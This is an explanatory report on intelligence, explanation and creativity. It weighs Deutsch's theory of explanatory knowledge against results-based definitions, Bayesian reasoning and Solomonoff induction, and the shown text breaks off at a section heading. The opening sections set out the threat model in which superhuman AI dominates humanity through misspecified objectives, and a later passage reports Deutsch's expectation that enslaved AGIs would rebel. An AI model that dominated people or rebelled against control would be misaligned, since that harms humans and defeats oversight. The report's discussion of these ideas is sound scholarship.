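# Creativity, explanatory knowledge and effective intelligence: what would make one mind superior to another

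## What the dispute is about

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would make one mind superior to another, and about whether a machine could ever stand above humans as humans stand above other animals. Much of the interest in the question comes from an argument about risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), that human muscles and teeth are nothing special. Humans dominate other animals because of their minds, so if they build a machine with a stronger mind, it might come to dominate them.

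The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave this worry its usual name, the gorilla problem. Gorillas and humans diverged around ten million years ago and still share almost 98% of their genes (Campanella, 2024, *Which AI Risks Matter?*), but humans now decide what happens to gorillas. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence. He concludes that humans will have to keep power forever over things far more powerful than themselves.

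The argument works only if "intelligence" keeps the same meaning throughout. If humans came to dominate the planet through a capacity that a creature either has or lacks, such as the capacity to explain things, then a machine that acquired it would have the same capacity as humans, and the comparison with gorillas would give no reason to expect the machine to surpass them. But if humans came to dominate through having more of something, such as skill at getting results, there is no obvious reason why that amount should stop at the human level, and the comparison does support that expectation.

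### Three kinds of superiority

One mind has *qualitative superiority* over another if it can think or understand things that the other could not, however long it had. The usual example is quantum mechanics, which humans can understand and apes cannot. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, the physicist David Deutsch says that the astronomer Martin Rees thinks extraterrestrials might likewise grasp something that humans cannot, a view Deutsch disagrees with.

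*Quantitative superiority* means that one mind does the same kinds of thinking as another, but faster, with more memory or in more copies. For example, two bookkeepers might add up the same ledger by the same method, but one takes an hour and the other a week.

*Competitive superiority* means winning, by whatever means, when goals conflict or resources are scarce. If two people want the same house, for example, the richer one gets it. Russell describes this kind of superiority when he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. His definition doesn't mention understanding, but it does involve a conflict of aims, which the short argument leaves out. Russell expects this conflict to arise because people will give machines fixed objectives and specify them badly, so the machines could end up working against human interests without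 having any desires of their own.

Any of the three can occur without the others. An unarmed physicist understands things that a gorilla never will, but would lose a fight with it. A farmer who thinks a thousand times as fast as the neighbours still has to wait until August for the wheat to ripen. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by searching through possible continuations, without having any thoughts that Kasparov could not have. Chess has fixed rules and leaves the loser unharmed, whereas the risk argument concerns a contest over resources in which almost anything is allowed.

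Even the history in the first premise is hard to interpret. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* lists three ways in which humans overcome stronger animals, which are technology such as spears and tranquiliser guns, strength of numbers, and cunning. Only cunning clearly belongs to the individual mind during the contest, because a hunter can inherit the spear and the hunting party without having invented either.

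The border between qualitative and quantitative superiority depends on the words "however long it had". Deutsch denies that any mind could be qualitatively superior to ours, but he grants that speed and memory set limits. His example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, which has many instances that no human could solve within the age of the universe. Strictly speaking, a person could understand a plan that took ten thousand years to work through, but for someone with a week to respond, it would in practice be beyond understanding.

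### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all mental work. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, summarises. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform "any current cognitive system", as the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* puts it. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can also do intellectual tasks that humans, in practice, cannot.

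The reading-group post uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Working faster is not interchangeable with adding people. Someone who works at ten times the normal speed will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps most when the work can be divided, and they then have to communicate.

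Speed and collective superintelligence are both quantitative superiority on a very large scale. Quality superintelligence is a weaker claim than qualitative superiority, because "in practice" is weaker than "never, however long". Bostrom could therefore be right about it even if Deutsch is right that no thought is permanently closed to humans. Bostrom also argues that each form could eventually build the others, so they differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can eventually reach. If so, it is only mildly reassuring that a machine would be "merely" faster.

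How much faster a machine would think than a person is uncertain. Bostrom's book puts the speed of electronic components at about ten million times that of neurons, but the speed of thinking also depends on how many steps the machine needs for a thought.

### Two ways of judging a mind

One camp looks at how a mind makes knowledge. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, in which people make guesses, then test them and argue against them. Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, builds his account of minds on this. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, meaning knowledge of why something is so rather than a rule that only predicts or works. He holds that anything that thinks in this sense must do it in fundamentally the same way, whether it is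 made of cells or silicon. He calls all such beings people, and also universal explainers, because he believes they can create any explanation that can be created. Since humans are already universal explainers, he rejects the idea that they could be to an AI as insects are to humans. But he writes that artificial people could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are".

The other camp judges intelligence by results. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they place no limits on how the agent works inside. They had collected more than 70 other definitions, and theirs became one of the closest to a consensus among researchers, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent machines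 to kill everyone, take a similar view in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion site to their 2025 book. They use the word for the capacity to predict and steer the world, whatever process produces it. They observe that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, and that this difference is real whether or not anyone can define it. If a machine did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, its effects on the world would be just as large even if people were right to object that it was not truly intelligent.

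It is possible to judge intelligence by results without ranking all minds on a single scale from mice to machines. Russell also defines intelligence by the achievement of objectives, but he thinks such a scale is useless for AI. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. He therefore does not expect AI to overtake human intelligence at a single moment.

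The two camps disagree less often than the tone of the debate suggests. Deutsch is mainly talking about what a mind could come to understand, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly talking about what it could do. Someone could agree with Deutsch that humans can understand anything an AI might think of, and still expect humans to lose to it. The camps do disagree about speed and memory. Deutsch calls it a fallacy to fear AIs because they will run on ever better hardware. He argues that the same technology will speed up human thought. Patel objected that human brains are not so easy to expand. This disagreement is about engineering and which technology arrives first, so a theory of explanation will not settle it.

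### What a universal computer can do

Deutsch's position rests partly on *computational universality*, the property of a machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory. A phone has this property, so it can do arithmetic, play chess or show a map, depending on the program its owner loads, without any change to its circuits. A simple pocket calculator is not universal because its circuits can only do arithmetic.

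Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a machine needs only a few elementary operations, such as reading a symbol, writing a symbol and choosing the next step according to what it has just read, to imitate any other computer one step at a time. With enough extra storage, a home computer from the 1980s could run the software of 2026, though it might take weeks or far longer to do what a modern machine does in a second. A patient clerk with a rule book and unlimited paper could run it too.

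Deutsch also argues from physics that an artificial mind must be possible. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he writes that some program on a general-purpose computer could emulate, in as fine detail as one likes, anything the laws of physics require physical objects to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do what a brain does. He also takes the brain itself to be a universal machine, so he thinks it could run the thoughts of any other mind.

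Universality concerns which programs a machine could run. It doesn't determine which programs the machine has, how it might get better ones or how long they would take. A new laptop is universal, but without a chess program it cannot beat a beginner at chess. People who judge minds by results care mostly about which programs a mind has and how long they take.

### Two meanings of AGI

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes a lot of confusion. Most writers use it for a system that matches or beats humans across most mental work. Campanella describes it as a machine "capable of beating humans at any cognitive task". Russell prefers the term "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans do.

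Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean an artificial person. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose to lose, switch halfway through to the most interesting continuation, or invent a new game. The Decoder reported his reply to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which he said that human thinking is primarily "about choosing motivations". He does not believe that anyone can test for AGI as one tests a piece of software. He therefore thinks that better AI brings AGI no closer. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, a note on one of Deutsch's talks, reports him as saying that AI and AGI are opposites when considered as computer programs.

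So a system could do nearly all the mental work people are now paid to do and still not meet Deutsch's definition, while an artificial person with no talent and no wish to work would meet it. The two meanings also lead to different advice. Russell wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Deutsch regards shackling an AGI's thinking as slavery, and expects some of the enslaved AGIs to rebel. Each could be right about the kind of system he has in mind, but problems arise when someone applies his advice to the other kind.

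### Effective intelligence

This report uses "effective intelligence" to mean what an agent achieves by all its means together, although the phrase has no standard definition. Bostrom used it in 2009 for what people boost with notepads, spreadsheets and visualisation software. An unsigned web page, *Effective vs Natural Intelligence*, uses it for a general capacity to cope with constraints, and contrasts that with what IQ tests measure, much as one might contrast a car's off-road performance with its horsepower. The idea is older than the phrase. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote of "amplifying intelligence" in 1956, according to IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification*, and around the same period the engineer Douglas Engelbart built an early hypertext system to amplify the intelligence of office workers.

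Effective intelligence here means what an agent can get done with the time, knowledge, tools and helpers it has. A surveyor has more of it with a working calculator and less when the battery dies, though the surveyor's brain hasn't changed. The agent can be a single mind, a company or a team of programs. More effective intelligence usually helps in a contest, but it is not the same as competitive superiority, since two rival firms can both become more capable in a year when only one wins the contract.

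Deutsch's view allows for enormous differences of this sort. In his 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School, he remarks that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm by turning to evil. He concludes that the danger is as old as the species and has nothing to do with AGI. Bostrom's readers could instead argue that if people who all share one kind of mind already differ by a factor of thousands, a machine could be far more capable than most of them without any new kind of thought, and its owners could copy it.

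## What an explanation is, and why it may matter more than prediction

Deutsch thinks people differ from other animals, and from present-day AI, because they create explanations. *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (Deutsch, 2015) defines a scientific explanation as a statement of what is there in reality, how it behaves, and how that accounts for whatever needed explaining. Explanatory knowledge is knowledge of this sort, and it need not be in words. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch argues that prehistoric people who learned fire-making by watching their elders must have guessed why an elder was cutting a groove in a piece of wood, because they could not otherwise have copied something so complicated.

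Philosophers have not settled on one account of explanation, as *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes, though they increasingly agree that good explanations identify stable structure that people can reuse elsewhere. In their classic 1948 account, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated an explanation as a sound deduction with at least one general law among its premises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" as an example of a law. They contrast it with "All members of a certain school board are bald", which might be just as true, but only by coincidence, so it would not explain why any of them is bald.

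### Predictions, rules of thumb and genes

*The Beginning of Infinity* (Deutsch, 2011) uses conjuring tricks to distinguish explanation from prediction. Someone who has seen many magic shows can predict that the cups will turn out to be empty and that the person in the box will survive the saw. These predictions come true every time, but the spectator still doesn't know how the tricks work. Deutsch calls such a prediction a *rule of thumb*, meaning that it adds no explanation to what people already take for granted. Rules of thumb work only in familiar circumstances. A spectator would need to know how the cups trick works to tell whether the conjurer could do it with lighted candles instead of balls.

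In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) imagines someone who knows nothing about the body but has a long list of medical rules of thumb, such as taking aspirin for a headache and ibuprofen if the aspirin fails. The list is useful, but only for the cases it covers. One of Elton's examples of a question that such a list wouldn't cover is what bleach in the fuel tank would do to a car.

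Genes also hold knowledge, in Deutsch's sense of the word. In *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, a podcast interview by the physicist Sean Carroll, Deutsch says one could infer from a bird's genome that the Earth has an atmosphere. But a genome reflects only the small part of the world that affected the bird's ancestors, and birds flew for millions of years without knowing why wings work. People can know about things that never affected their ancestors. Deutsch's example is a bottle of champagne in the fridge of a team searching for signals from extraterrestrials. To predict when the cork will pop, you would need to know whether extraterrestrials exist.

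Prediction and explanation are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Deutsch himself holds that every prediction involves some explanation. Even the spectator's rule depends on knowing that the performance is a show. Otherwise, the rule would imply that saws are harmless. A theory can also explain some things but not others. Newton's law of gravity explains the tides, but not why masses attract each other.

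In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch argues against instrumentalism, the view held by some philosophers and scientists that prediction is all science can offer. He imagines an oracle that can foretell the result of any experiment. If engineers described a spaceship to the oracle, they would learn that the spaceship was going to explode, but not how to design one that wouldn't. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, see the instrumentalist attitude in physicists who take a "shut up and calculate" approach to quantum theory.

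However, the engineers could submit one design after another until the oracle approved one. There are far too many possible designs to try them all, and nearly all of them would fail. Engineers who understood why the first ship exploded could skip most of the bad ones. So an explanation is worth more than a prediction partly because it reduces the number of designs to try, and someone who could search fast enough might partly make up for not having one.

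### Conjecture and criticism

In Popper's account, the search for an explanation starts with a problem, which is a conflict between ideas. For example, unsupported things fall, but the stars stay up. Someone then guesses a solution, usually by altering or combining existing ideas. People criticise the guess by checking whether it contradicts itself or clashes with other things they know, and they test it by experiment if they can. They drop it or repair it, and whatever survives leads to new problems.

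In this account, people need some theory before they can decide what to look at or what they are seeing, and they use observation to choose between guesses they have already made. Velthoven and Marcus illustrate this with Popper's point that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. Popper also denied that another white swan makes the theory even slightly more probable. Velthoven and Marcus agree with him, but admit that mainstream science works on quite different assumptions.

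A single contrary result doesn't settle whether a theory is false, because every experiment also depends on assumptions about the equipment. Deutsch gives the example of neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light, in conflict with general relativity. The cause was a badly attached optical cable. He concludes that a conflicting result only makes a theory problematic, and that refuting it also requires a rival theory that is a good explanation and accounts for the same facts. The most useful experiment is therefore a *crucial test*, in which two good explanations predict different results.

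Most ideas never get as far as an experiment. *Book Review*, a summary of Deutsch's 2011 book, repeats his example of the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test this theory, but nobody should bother, because it gives no account of how grass would cure a cold, or of why the dose is one kilogram and not two. Deutsch's 2015 paper lists three marks of a bad explanation:

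- it seems not to account for what it is meant to explain
- it seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good
- it could easily be adapted to account for anything.

Deutsch contrasts all this with *induction*, the idea that people derive theories by extending patterns in their experience. He had seen thousands of dates that began with "19", but on the last day of 1999 he expected the next one to begin with "20". This is a good objection to blindly extending a single pattern, but it is weaker against a learner who has also seen page numbers go from 199 to 200 and could expect the same of years. Deutsch would reply that treating years as a case of counting is already a theory. That is fair, but a learner might still have found that theory by looking for patterns that fit many kinds of data.

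Popper's account does not describe how people come up with good guesses, which is a large gap. According to Elton, Popper regarded that as a question for psychologists. Deutsch's paper does not describe how people do this either.

### "Hard to vary" and reach

Scientific theories and myths are both guesses, and some myths are testable, so Deutsch needed another way to tell them apart. In his talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch (2009) proposed that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of what it explains.

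His main example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, the goddess of agriculture, negotiates her release, but Persephone has to eat a magic seed that compels her to go back once a year. While she is away, Demeter is sad and makes the world cold. The myth is an explanation because it gives a supposed cause of winter. It is also testable. It implies that winter comes to the whole Earth at the same time, so a trip to Australia would have refuted it.

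But almost any detail of the Demeter myth could be different. In a Norse story, winter comes when the god Freyr is losing a war against the forces of cold, and this accounts for winter about as well. If a Greek traveller had reported that Australia is warm during the Greek winter, a storyteller could have added that Demeter sends the warmth there when she is sad.

The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.4 degrees and keeps pointing in the same direction as the Earth goes round the sun. Each hemisphere therefore leans towards the sun for half of the year and away from it for the other half. The height of the midday sun follows by geometry. In London, at a latitude of 51.5 degrees, it is 90 − 51.5 + 23.4, or about 62 degrees, in June and 90 − 51.5 − 23.4, or about 15 degrees, in December. The sunlight falling on flat ground is proportional to the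 sine of that angle, so, ignoring the effect of the air, London gets about 3.4 times as much midday sunlight in June as in December, and the June days are also longer.

Nobody can adjust this explanation to fit different facts. If Australia and London both had winter in July, no angle of tilt would explain it. As Elton points out, the explanation has only a few free parameters, such as the angle of tilt, which astronomers can measure independently. The explanation also has to agree with everything else they know about light and spinning bodies.

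Deutsch uses the word *reach* for an explanation's ability to solve problems beyond those it was created to solve. Someone in Greece who worked out that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons could have used that explanation to predict the midnight sun in the Arctic, or the seasons on Mars. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) follows Deutsch in attributing reach to the fact that good explanations are hard to vary. This is plausible, because an explanation whose details depend on geometry and optics also applies outside Greece.

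Other philosophers have reached a similar view in a different way. According to *Explanations from contemporary quantum theories* (2011), Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward call one explanation deeper than another if people can use it to answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. We can use the tilt explanation to work out that a planet with no tilt would have almost no seasons of this kind, but we can't use the myth to work out what would happen on a planet without Demeter.

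An explanation can be hard to vary and still be false. Deutsch tells Carroll that Galileo preferred circular orbits to Kepler's ellipses because circles left less to explain. All circles have the same shape, but an ellipse can be more or less stretched, so its particular shape needs explaining. By this measure the circular theory was harder to vary, but it was wrong. Deutsch accepts that a good explanation may be less true than a bad one. His criterion helps people choose which explanations to take seriously, but they still need evidence.

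### From good explanations to general power

Deutsch draws a much larger conclusion from reach. He argues that anything the laws of nature permit is achievable, given the right knowledge. *Book Review* quotes his argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some physical change breaks no law of nature, but that nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew.
2. That would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it.
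3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation, which must be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
4. So a law of nature would forbid the change after all, which contradicts the first step.

The third step, the assumption that every regularity has an explanation, is the most doubtful. Deutsch treats anyone who denies it as a believer in magic. But even if he is right, the conclusion implies less about the power of explanations than it seems to.

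A change can be achievable given the right knowledge, in Deutsch's sense, even if nobody can find that knowledge. Suppose a stranger wants to open a file locked with a random 256-bit key. No law of nature stops the stranger from typing in the key and opening the file within a minute, so the change is achievable in this sense. But if the only way to find the key is to try one after another, the stranger will almost certainly never open the file.

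The key is also just a string of digits that works, not an explanation. The argument therefore shows, at most, that any possible change could be brought about with the right knowledge, which might include rules of thumb, lists of measurements or lucky finds. Genes and traditional crafts achieve a great deal with such knowledge, and technology can improve for generations without anyone understanding why it works.

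Explanations seem to matter most when people want something far from anything they have tried. Elton contrasts the light bulb, which Edison developed by trial and error, with the first nuclear weapon, which he doubts anyone could have built that way. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion, so there were no near misses to learn from. Physicists had to work out from theory what would happen. This supports a more modest version of Deutsch's claim, in which creating explanations opens up possibilities that trial and error would be very unlikely to reach in any reasonable time.

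### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians admire good explanations and think that ordinary probability theory already accounts for what Deutsch values in them. A Bayesian gives each theory a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and updates it according to how strongly the theory predicted what happened.

Suppose a house has three lamps in its window, each either on or off in the evening. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. One neighbour thinks spirits control the lamps and might do anything, so this theory gives each pattern a probability of 1/8. Another thinks a timer always switches on the two outer lamps and leaves the middle one off. This theory gives that pattern a probability of 1 and every other pattern 0.

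In the evening, the two outer lamps come on. The timer theory made this result eight times as probable as the spirit theory did, so if the theories started out equally credible, the timer theory now has a credence of 8/9. The spirit theory lost credence because it would have fitted any result. It lacks the virtue that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *precision*. A precise theory concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes and rules out the rest.

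This comparison is fair only if the second neighbour proposed the timer theory before looking. There are eight possible timer theories, one for each pattern, so one of them was bound to fit. If a Bayesian divides the starting credence for timers equally among the eight, the one that fits starts with an eighth of the spirit theory's credence, and the first evening's evidence only makes the two equal. On the second evening, the spirit theory still allows all eight patterns, while the surviving timer theory allows one. If the same lamps come on again, the timer theory becomes eight times as credible as the spirit theory. This is why it matters that people make predictions in advance, which is harder to see if we only ask whether an explanation is hard to vary.

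The myths of Demeter and Freyr could be adjusted to give exactly the same predictions, and then no observation would favour either. Bayesians deal with this in their starting credences. If a dozen gods would fit the story equally well, each version gets only a twelfth of the credence that the whole family of stories deserves.

Deutsch rejects the entire approach. He points out to Carroll that vague theories are more probable than specific ones, since they can be true in more ways. If scientists wanted high probability, they would avoid saying anything definite. He also thinks quantum theory and general relativity are both false, because they contradict each other. He still relies on both, and grants that each is a very good approximation where people now use it. A Bayesian can accept that too, by giving high credence to the claim that a theory is accurate within certain limits and low credence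 to the claim that it is exactly true.

Deutsch's more technical objection comes from a theorem by Popper and the philosopher David Miller. According to Popper and Miller, the part of the timer theory that goes beyond the evidence is the statement "if the two outer lamps come on, the timer theory is true", understood as denying only that the lamps come on *and* the theory is false. Before the first evening, with the two theories equally credible, that combination has a probability of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, so the statement has a credence of 15/16, or about 94%. After the lamps come on, its credence equals that of the timer theory, 8/9, or about 89%. The evidence raised the credence of the theory from 50% to 89% but lowered the credence of the statement. Popper and Miller proved that evidence can never raise the credence of the part that, in their view, goes beyond it.

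The mathematics is correct, but it is less clear that it matters. The "if" statement began with such a high credence mainly because it would have been true whenever some other pattern appeared. The neighbours want to know what the lamps will do tomorrow, and their credence that the outer two will come on again rises from 56% to 90%. This result depends on their initial assumption that the timer does the same thing every evening, and Popper and Deutsch could object to that. But the neighbours can state the assumption openly and drop it if the lamps do something different.

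### Where new guesses come from

Deutsch has a simpler objection that doesn't depend on any theorem. In his 2019 essay, he writes that updating "cannot generate novel guesses" and can at best choose among existing ones. In the example, the neighbours thought of spirits and timers before they calculated anything. If the real cause is a cat walking across the switches and neither neighbour has thought of it, updating will not produce that explanation.

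*Solomonoff induction*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is an attempt to get round this problem by including every candidate from the start. It works on any data that one can write as a string of zeros and ones:

1. Consider every possible program for some universal computer.
2. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that a program of L bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>. A 10-bit program then counts for about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit program.
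3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next digit, according to their weights.

Nobody has to think of the right theory, because if any program produces the data, it is already on the list. In that case, the method also makes only a limited number of mistakes. The weights add up to at most 1, and each time the vote is wrong, the discarded programs hold at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program is never discarded, so the total never falls below 2<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the length of the correct program. The vote can therefore be wrong at most L times. If a program of 1,000 bits produces the data, Solomonoff's method makes no more than 1,000 mistakes, however long the data continues.

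So a purely inductive method can, in principle, choose theories that nobody has thought of yet. In practice, nobody can run the method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever produce another digit. Even checking only the programs of exactly 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, would take too long. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> of them, and a computer that checked a billion billion every second would need 40,000 years.

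Any real thinker must find good candidates early, without listing the bad ones. Deutsch agrees that the quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. He adds that people change what they are looking for as they search, whereas Solomonoff's method always aims to predict the next digit. The dispute is therefore partly about what makes a search efficient and partly about whether anyone can fix its aim in advance.

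It is also unclear whether a winning program would be an explanation. In *deutsch and yudkowsky on scientific explanation*, an online discussion, one commenter objects that Solomonoff's method deals in programs that output predictions, and that a program can predict correctly without describing what is really there. Another replies that if the universe is computable, some program must correspond to it, and that observations eliminate the programs that don't fit. But different programs can produce the same output, just as myths about different gods can account for the same winter. And a program that simulated the whole world perfectly might be as hard to understand as the world, so a physicist who wanted to learn general relativity from it would have to study it much as physicists now study nature. Similarly, some real AI models predict orbits well without having learned the law behind them.

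### Attempts to measure "hard to vary"

Critics complain that there is no agreed way to tell how hard an explanation is to vary. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, a blog post, argues that "hard to vary" amounts to "I can't see how to change it without breaking it", which describes the imagination of the person judging the explanation rather than the explanation. The lack of a measure has practical consequences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who work on explaining how neural networks produce their outputs, cite two groups of researchers who proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same network, both of which had seemed valid.

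Elton tries to make the idea precise by separating two kinds of variation. *Internal* variability is how much one can change a theory without changing its predictions, as when a storyteller swaps one god for another. Elton suggests measuring it by counting the different models that fit the data equally well. *External* variability is how much one has to change a theory to fit new data, which he suggests measuring by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that fits. He admits that the models are hard to count and that no computer can calculate the shortest program in general. He also notes that someone must decide which changes to allow, because with enough changes any explanation can become any other.

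Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a formula. They score an explanation E as

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. They call E hard to vary if this score is at a local maximum, which means that no small edit to E would improve it. With logarithms to base 2, the timer theory scores 3 points more than the spirit theory for accuracy on the first evening, because 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. If complexity is length in bits, the timer theory therefore comes out ahead as long as it is less than three bits longer.

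If a Bayesian gives each theory a starting credence that halves with every extra bit of length, as Solomonoff did, the formula's score is the logarithm of the updated credence, apart from a constant. So the formal version of Deutsch's criterion ranks theories exactly as the method he rejects would. It also does not capture his own example well. Replacing Demeter with a god whose name is equally long leaves the myth's score unchanged. Since swaps like this don't improve the score, they don't stop the myth from counting as hard to vary unless the definition excludes ties.

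Deutsch would expect such formulas to fall short. He tells Carroll that nobody can formalise what a good explanation is, because people can always invent new ways of explaining things. He compares this to mathematics, where any fixed set of rules for proofs leaves some truths unprovable. He denies that this makes the quality of an explanation a matter of taste, since people can still argue about whether a particular explanation is good and change their minds. Such argument works well for the seasons, since hardly anyone would defend the Demeter myth. It helps less when people disagree about whether a machine has explained something or only predicted it, because they have no measurement to appeal to and must argue each case separately.

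## What creativity is, and whether a program can have it

In Popper's account, knowledge starts with guesses, but he doesn't explain how people come up with good ones. People usually call this ability creativity, but they define it in several ways, and a program can be creative by one definition and not by another.

### New and valuable

Researchers commonly call a work creative if it is original and also effective or valuable. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) calls this the "standard definition". A random string of letters is original but useless, and a photocopied sonnet is good but not original, so neither counts as creative. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden adds that a creative idea must also be surprising.

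Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of human history, as New Art Examiner's *Creativity Art* explains. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had a new idea in the personal sense, although Euclid had already proved it. The personal sense is more useful for studying how minds work, but it is hard to apply to an AI model trained on much of the internet, because the idea might have appeared in the training text.

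A program can do better than people on tests of originality but worse on tests of value. Budd and Scarfe cite a 2024 comparison in which the language model GPT-4 beat people at three tests of unusual thinking, such as listing alternative uses for a common object. In another comparison from that year, people beat GPT-4 and six other models at practical puzzles, such as heating a pizza in a hotel room with an iron, some foil and a hairdryer. GPT-4 came close, and all these models are now long out of date.

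Boden is best known for dividing creativity into three kinds. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poet does with a new metaphor. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within a "conceptual space", a style or theory with its own rules. Writing a new fugue is an example. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules to allow ideas that the old ones excluded. Composers did this when they gave up writing in a key, and Einstein did it when he stopped treating gravity as a force.

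Boden thought that most human achievements, including most Nobel Prizes, came from exploring rather than transforming. The border between the two is vague. The first artist to make a collage transformed painting, but only explored the space of things one can stick to a canvas. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) argues that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, and that whether a computer could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer.

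### Explanations that were not in the input

Deutsch thinks that question has an answer, because he cares about the creation of new explanations. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an online post by someone who shares his view, describes these as explanations that past data did not contain. It concludes that language models are not creative, because they only remix what exists.

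The objection that a program only remixes existing material is weak by itself. Every English novel rearranges the same 26 letters, and some are still new. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), an interview by the investor Naval Ravikant, Deutsch agrees, saying that the only mistake in "creativity is just mixing things together" is the word "just". The people who first banged rocks together could not have built a skyscraper, so something must have been added since. He makes the same point about evolution. None of the ancestors of the first flying animals could fly, even though every step towards flight was a small change to what was already there.

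In Deutsch's view, evolution creates knowledge but cannot create explanations, and this limits what it can produce, because a species has to survive every intermediate step. The bombardier beetle's ability to squirt boiling water at its enemies could develop gradually, he argues, because cold water is slightly useful for this and warm water is a little better. But a half-working campfire is no use, and Deutsch told Naval in 2023 that this is why no species evolved the ability to make one. An engineer, by contrast, can imagine an aeroplane with paper wings, see what is wrong with it and reject it without anyone getting hurt.

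A program can also make such leaps safely by simulating its options instead of relying on explanations. A chess program, for example, considers thousands of losing lines before each move without playing them. Any program whose simulation is accurate enough can pass through bad ideas on the way to good ones.

### Open-endedness

Researchers who study evolving systems use a different notion, *open-endedness*, for processes such as biological evolution and human technology that keep producing new and interesting things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give it a mathematical definition. A system produces a series of things, which they call artifacts, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after studying the first t, and let E stand for the average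 over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- *Novelty*: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ for which E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning, something harder to predict always lies ahead.
- *Learnability*: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the series always helps.

Suppose someone studies ten of a setter's crosswords, then gets 40% of the clues wrong in the twentieth and 80% wrong in the hundredth. The rising error rate shows that the crosswords are novel. They are also learnable if the same person would get only 30% wrong in the hundredth after studying the first ninety.

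A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition because, once the viewer knows it is static, later images are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels at random fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

The definition leaves out explanations, goals and the system's inner workings, and whether a system meets it depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student would find it open-ended, but a mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien expert would find nothing new in them. A machine whose ideas no human could follow would therefore not be open-ended for human observers, however inventive it was.

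By this definition, even a program with a fixed goal can be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as an example. Google DeepMind's Go program kept finding winning moves that human professionals would rarely have considered. People who studied its games played better against it, but it went on to find strategies that beat them too. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended but narrow, because playing Go cannot lead to the discovery of a new medicine. They also think a superhuman AI would eventually have to create and refute its own explanations, citing Deutsch.

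### The argument from chess

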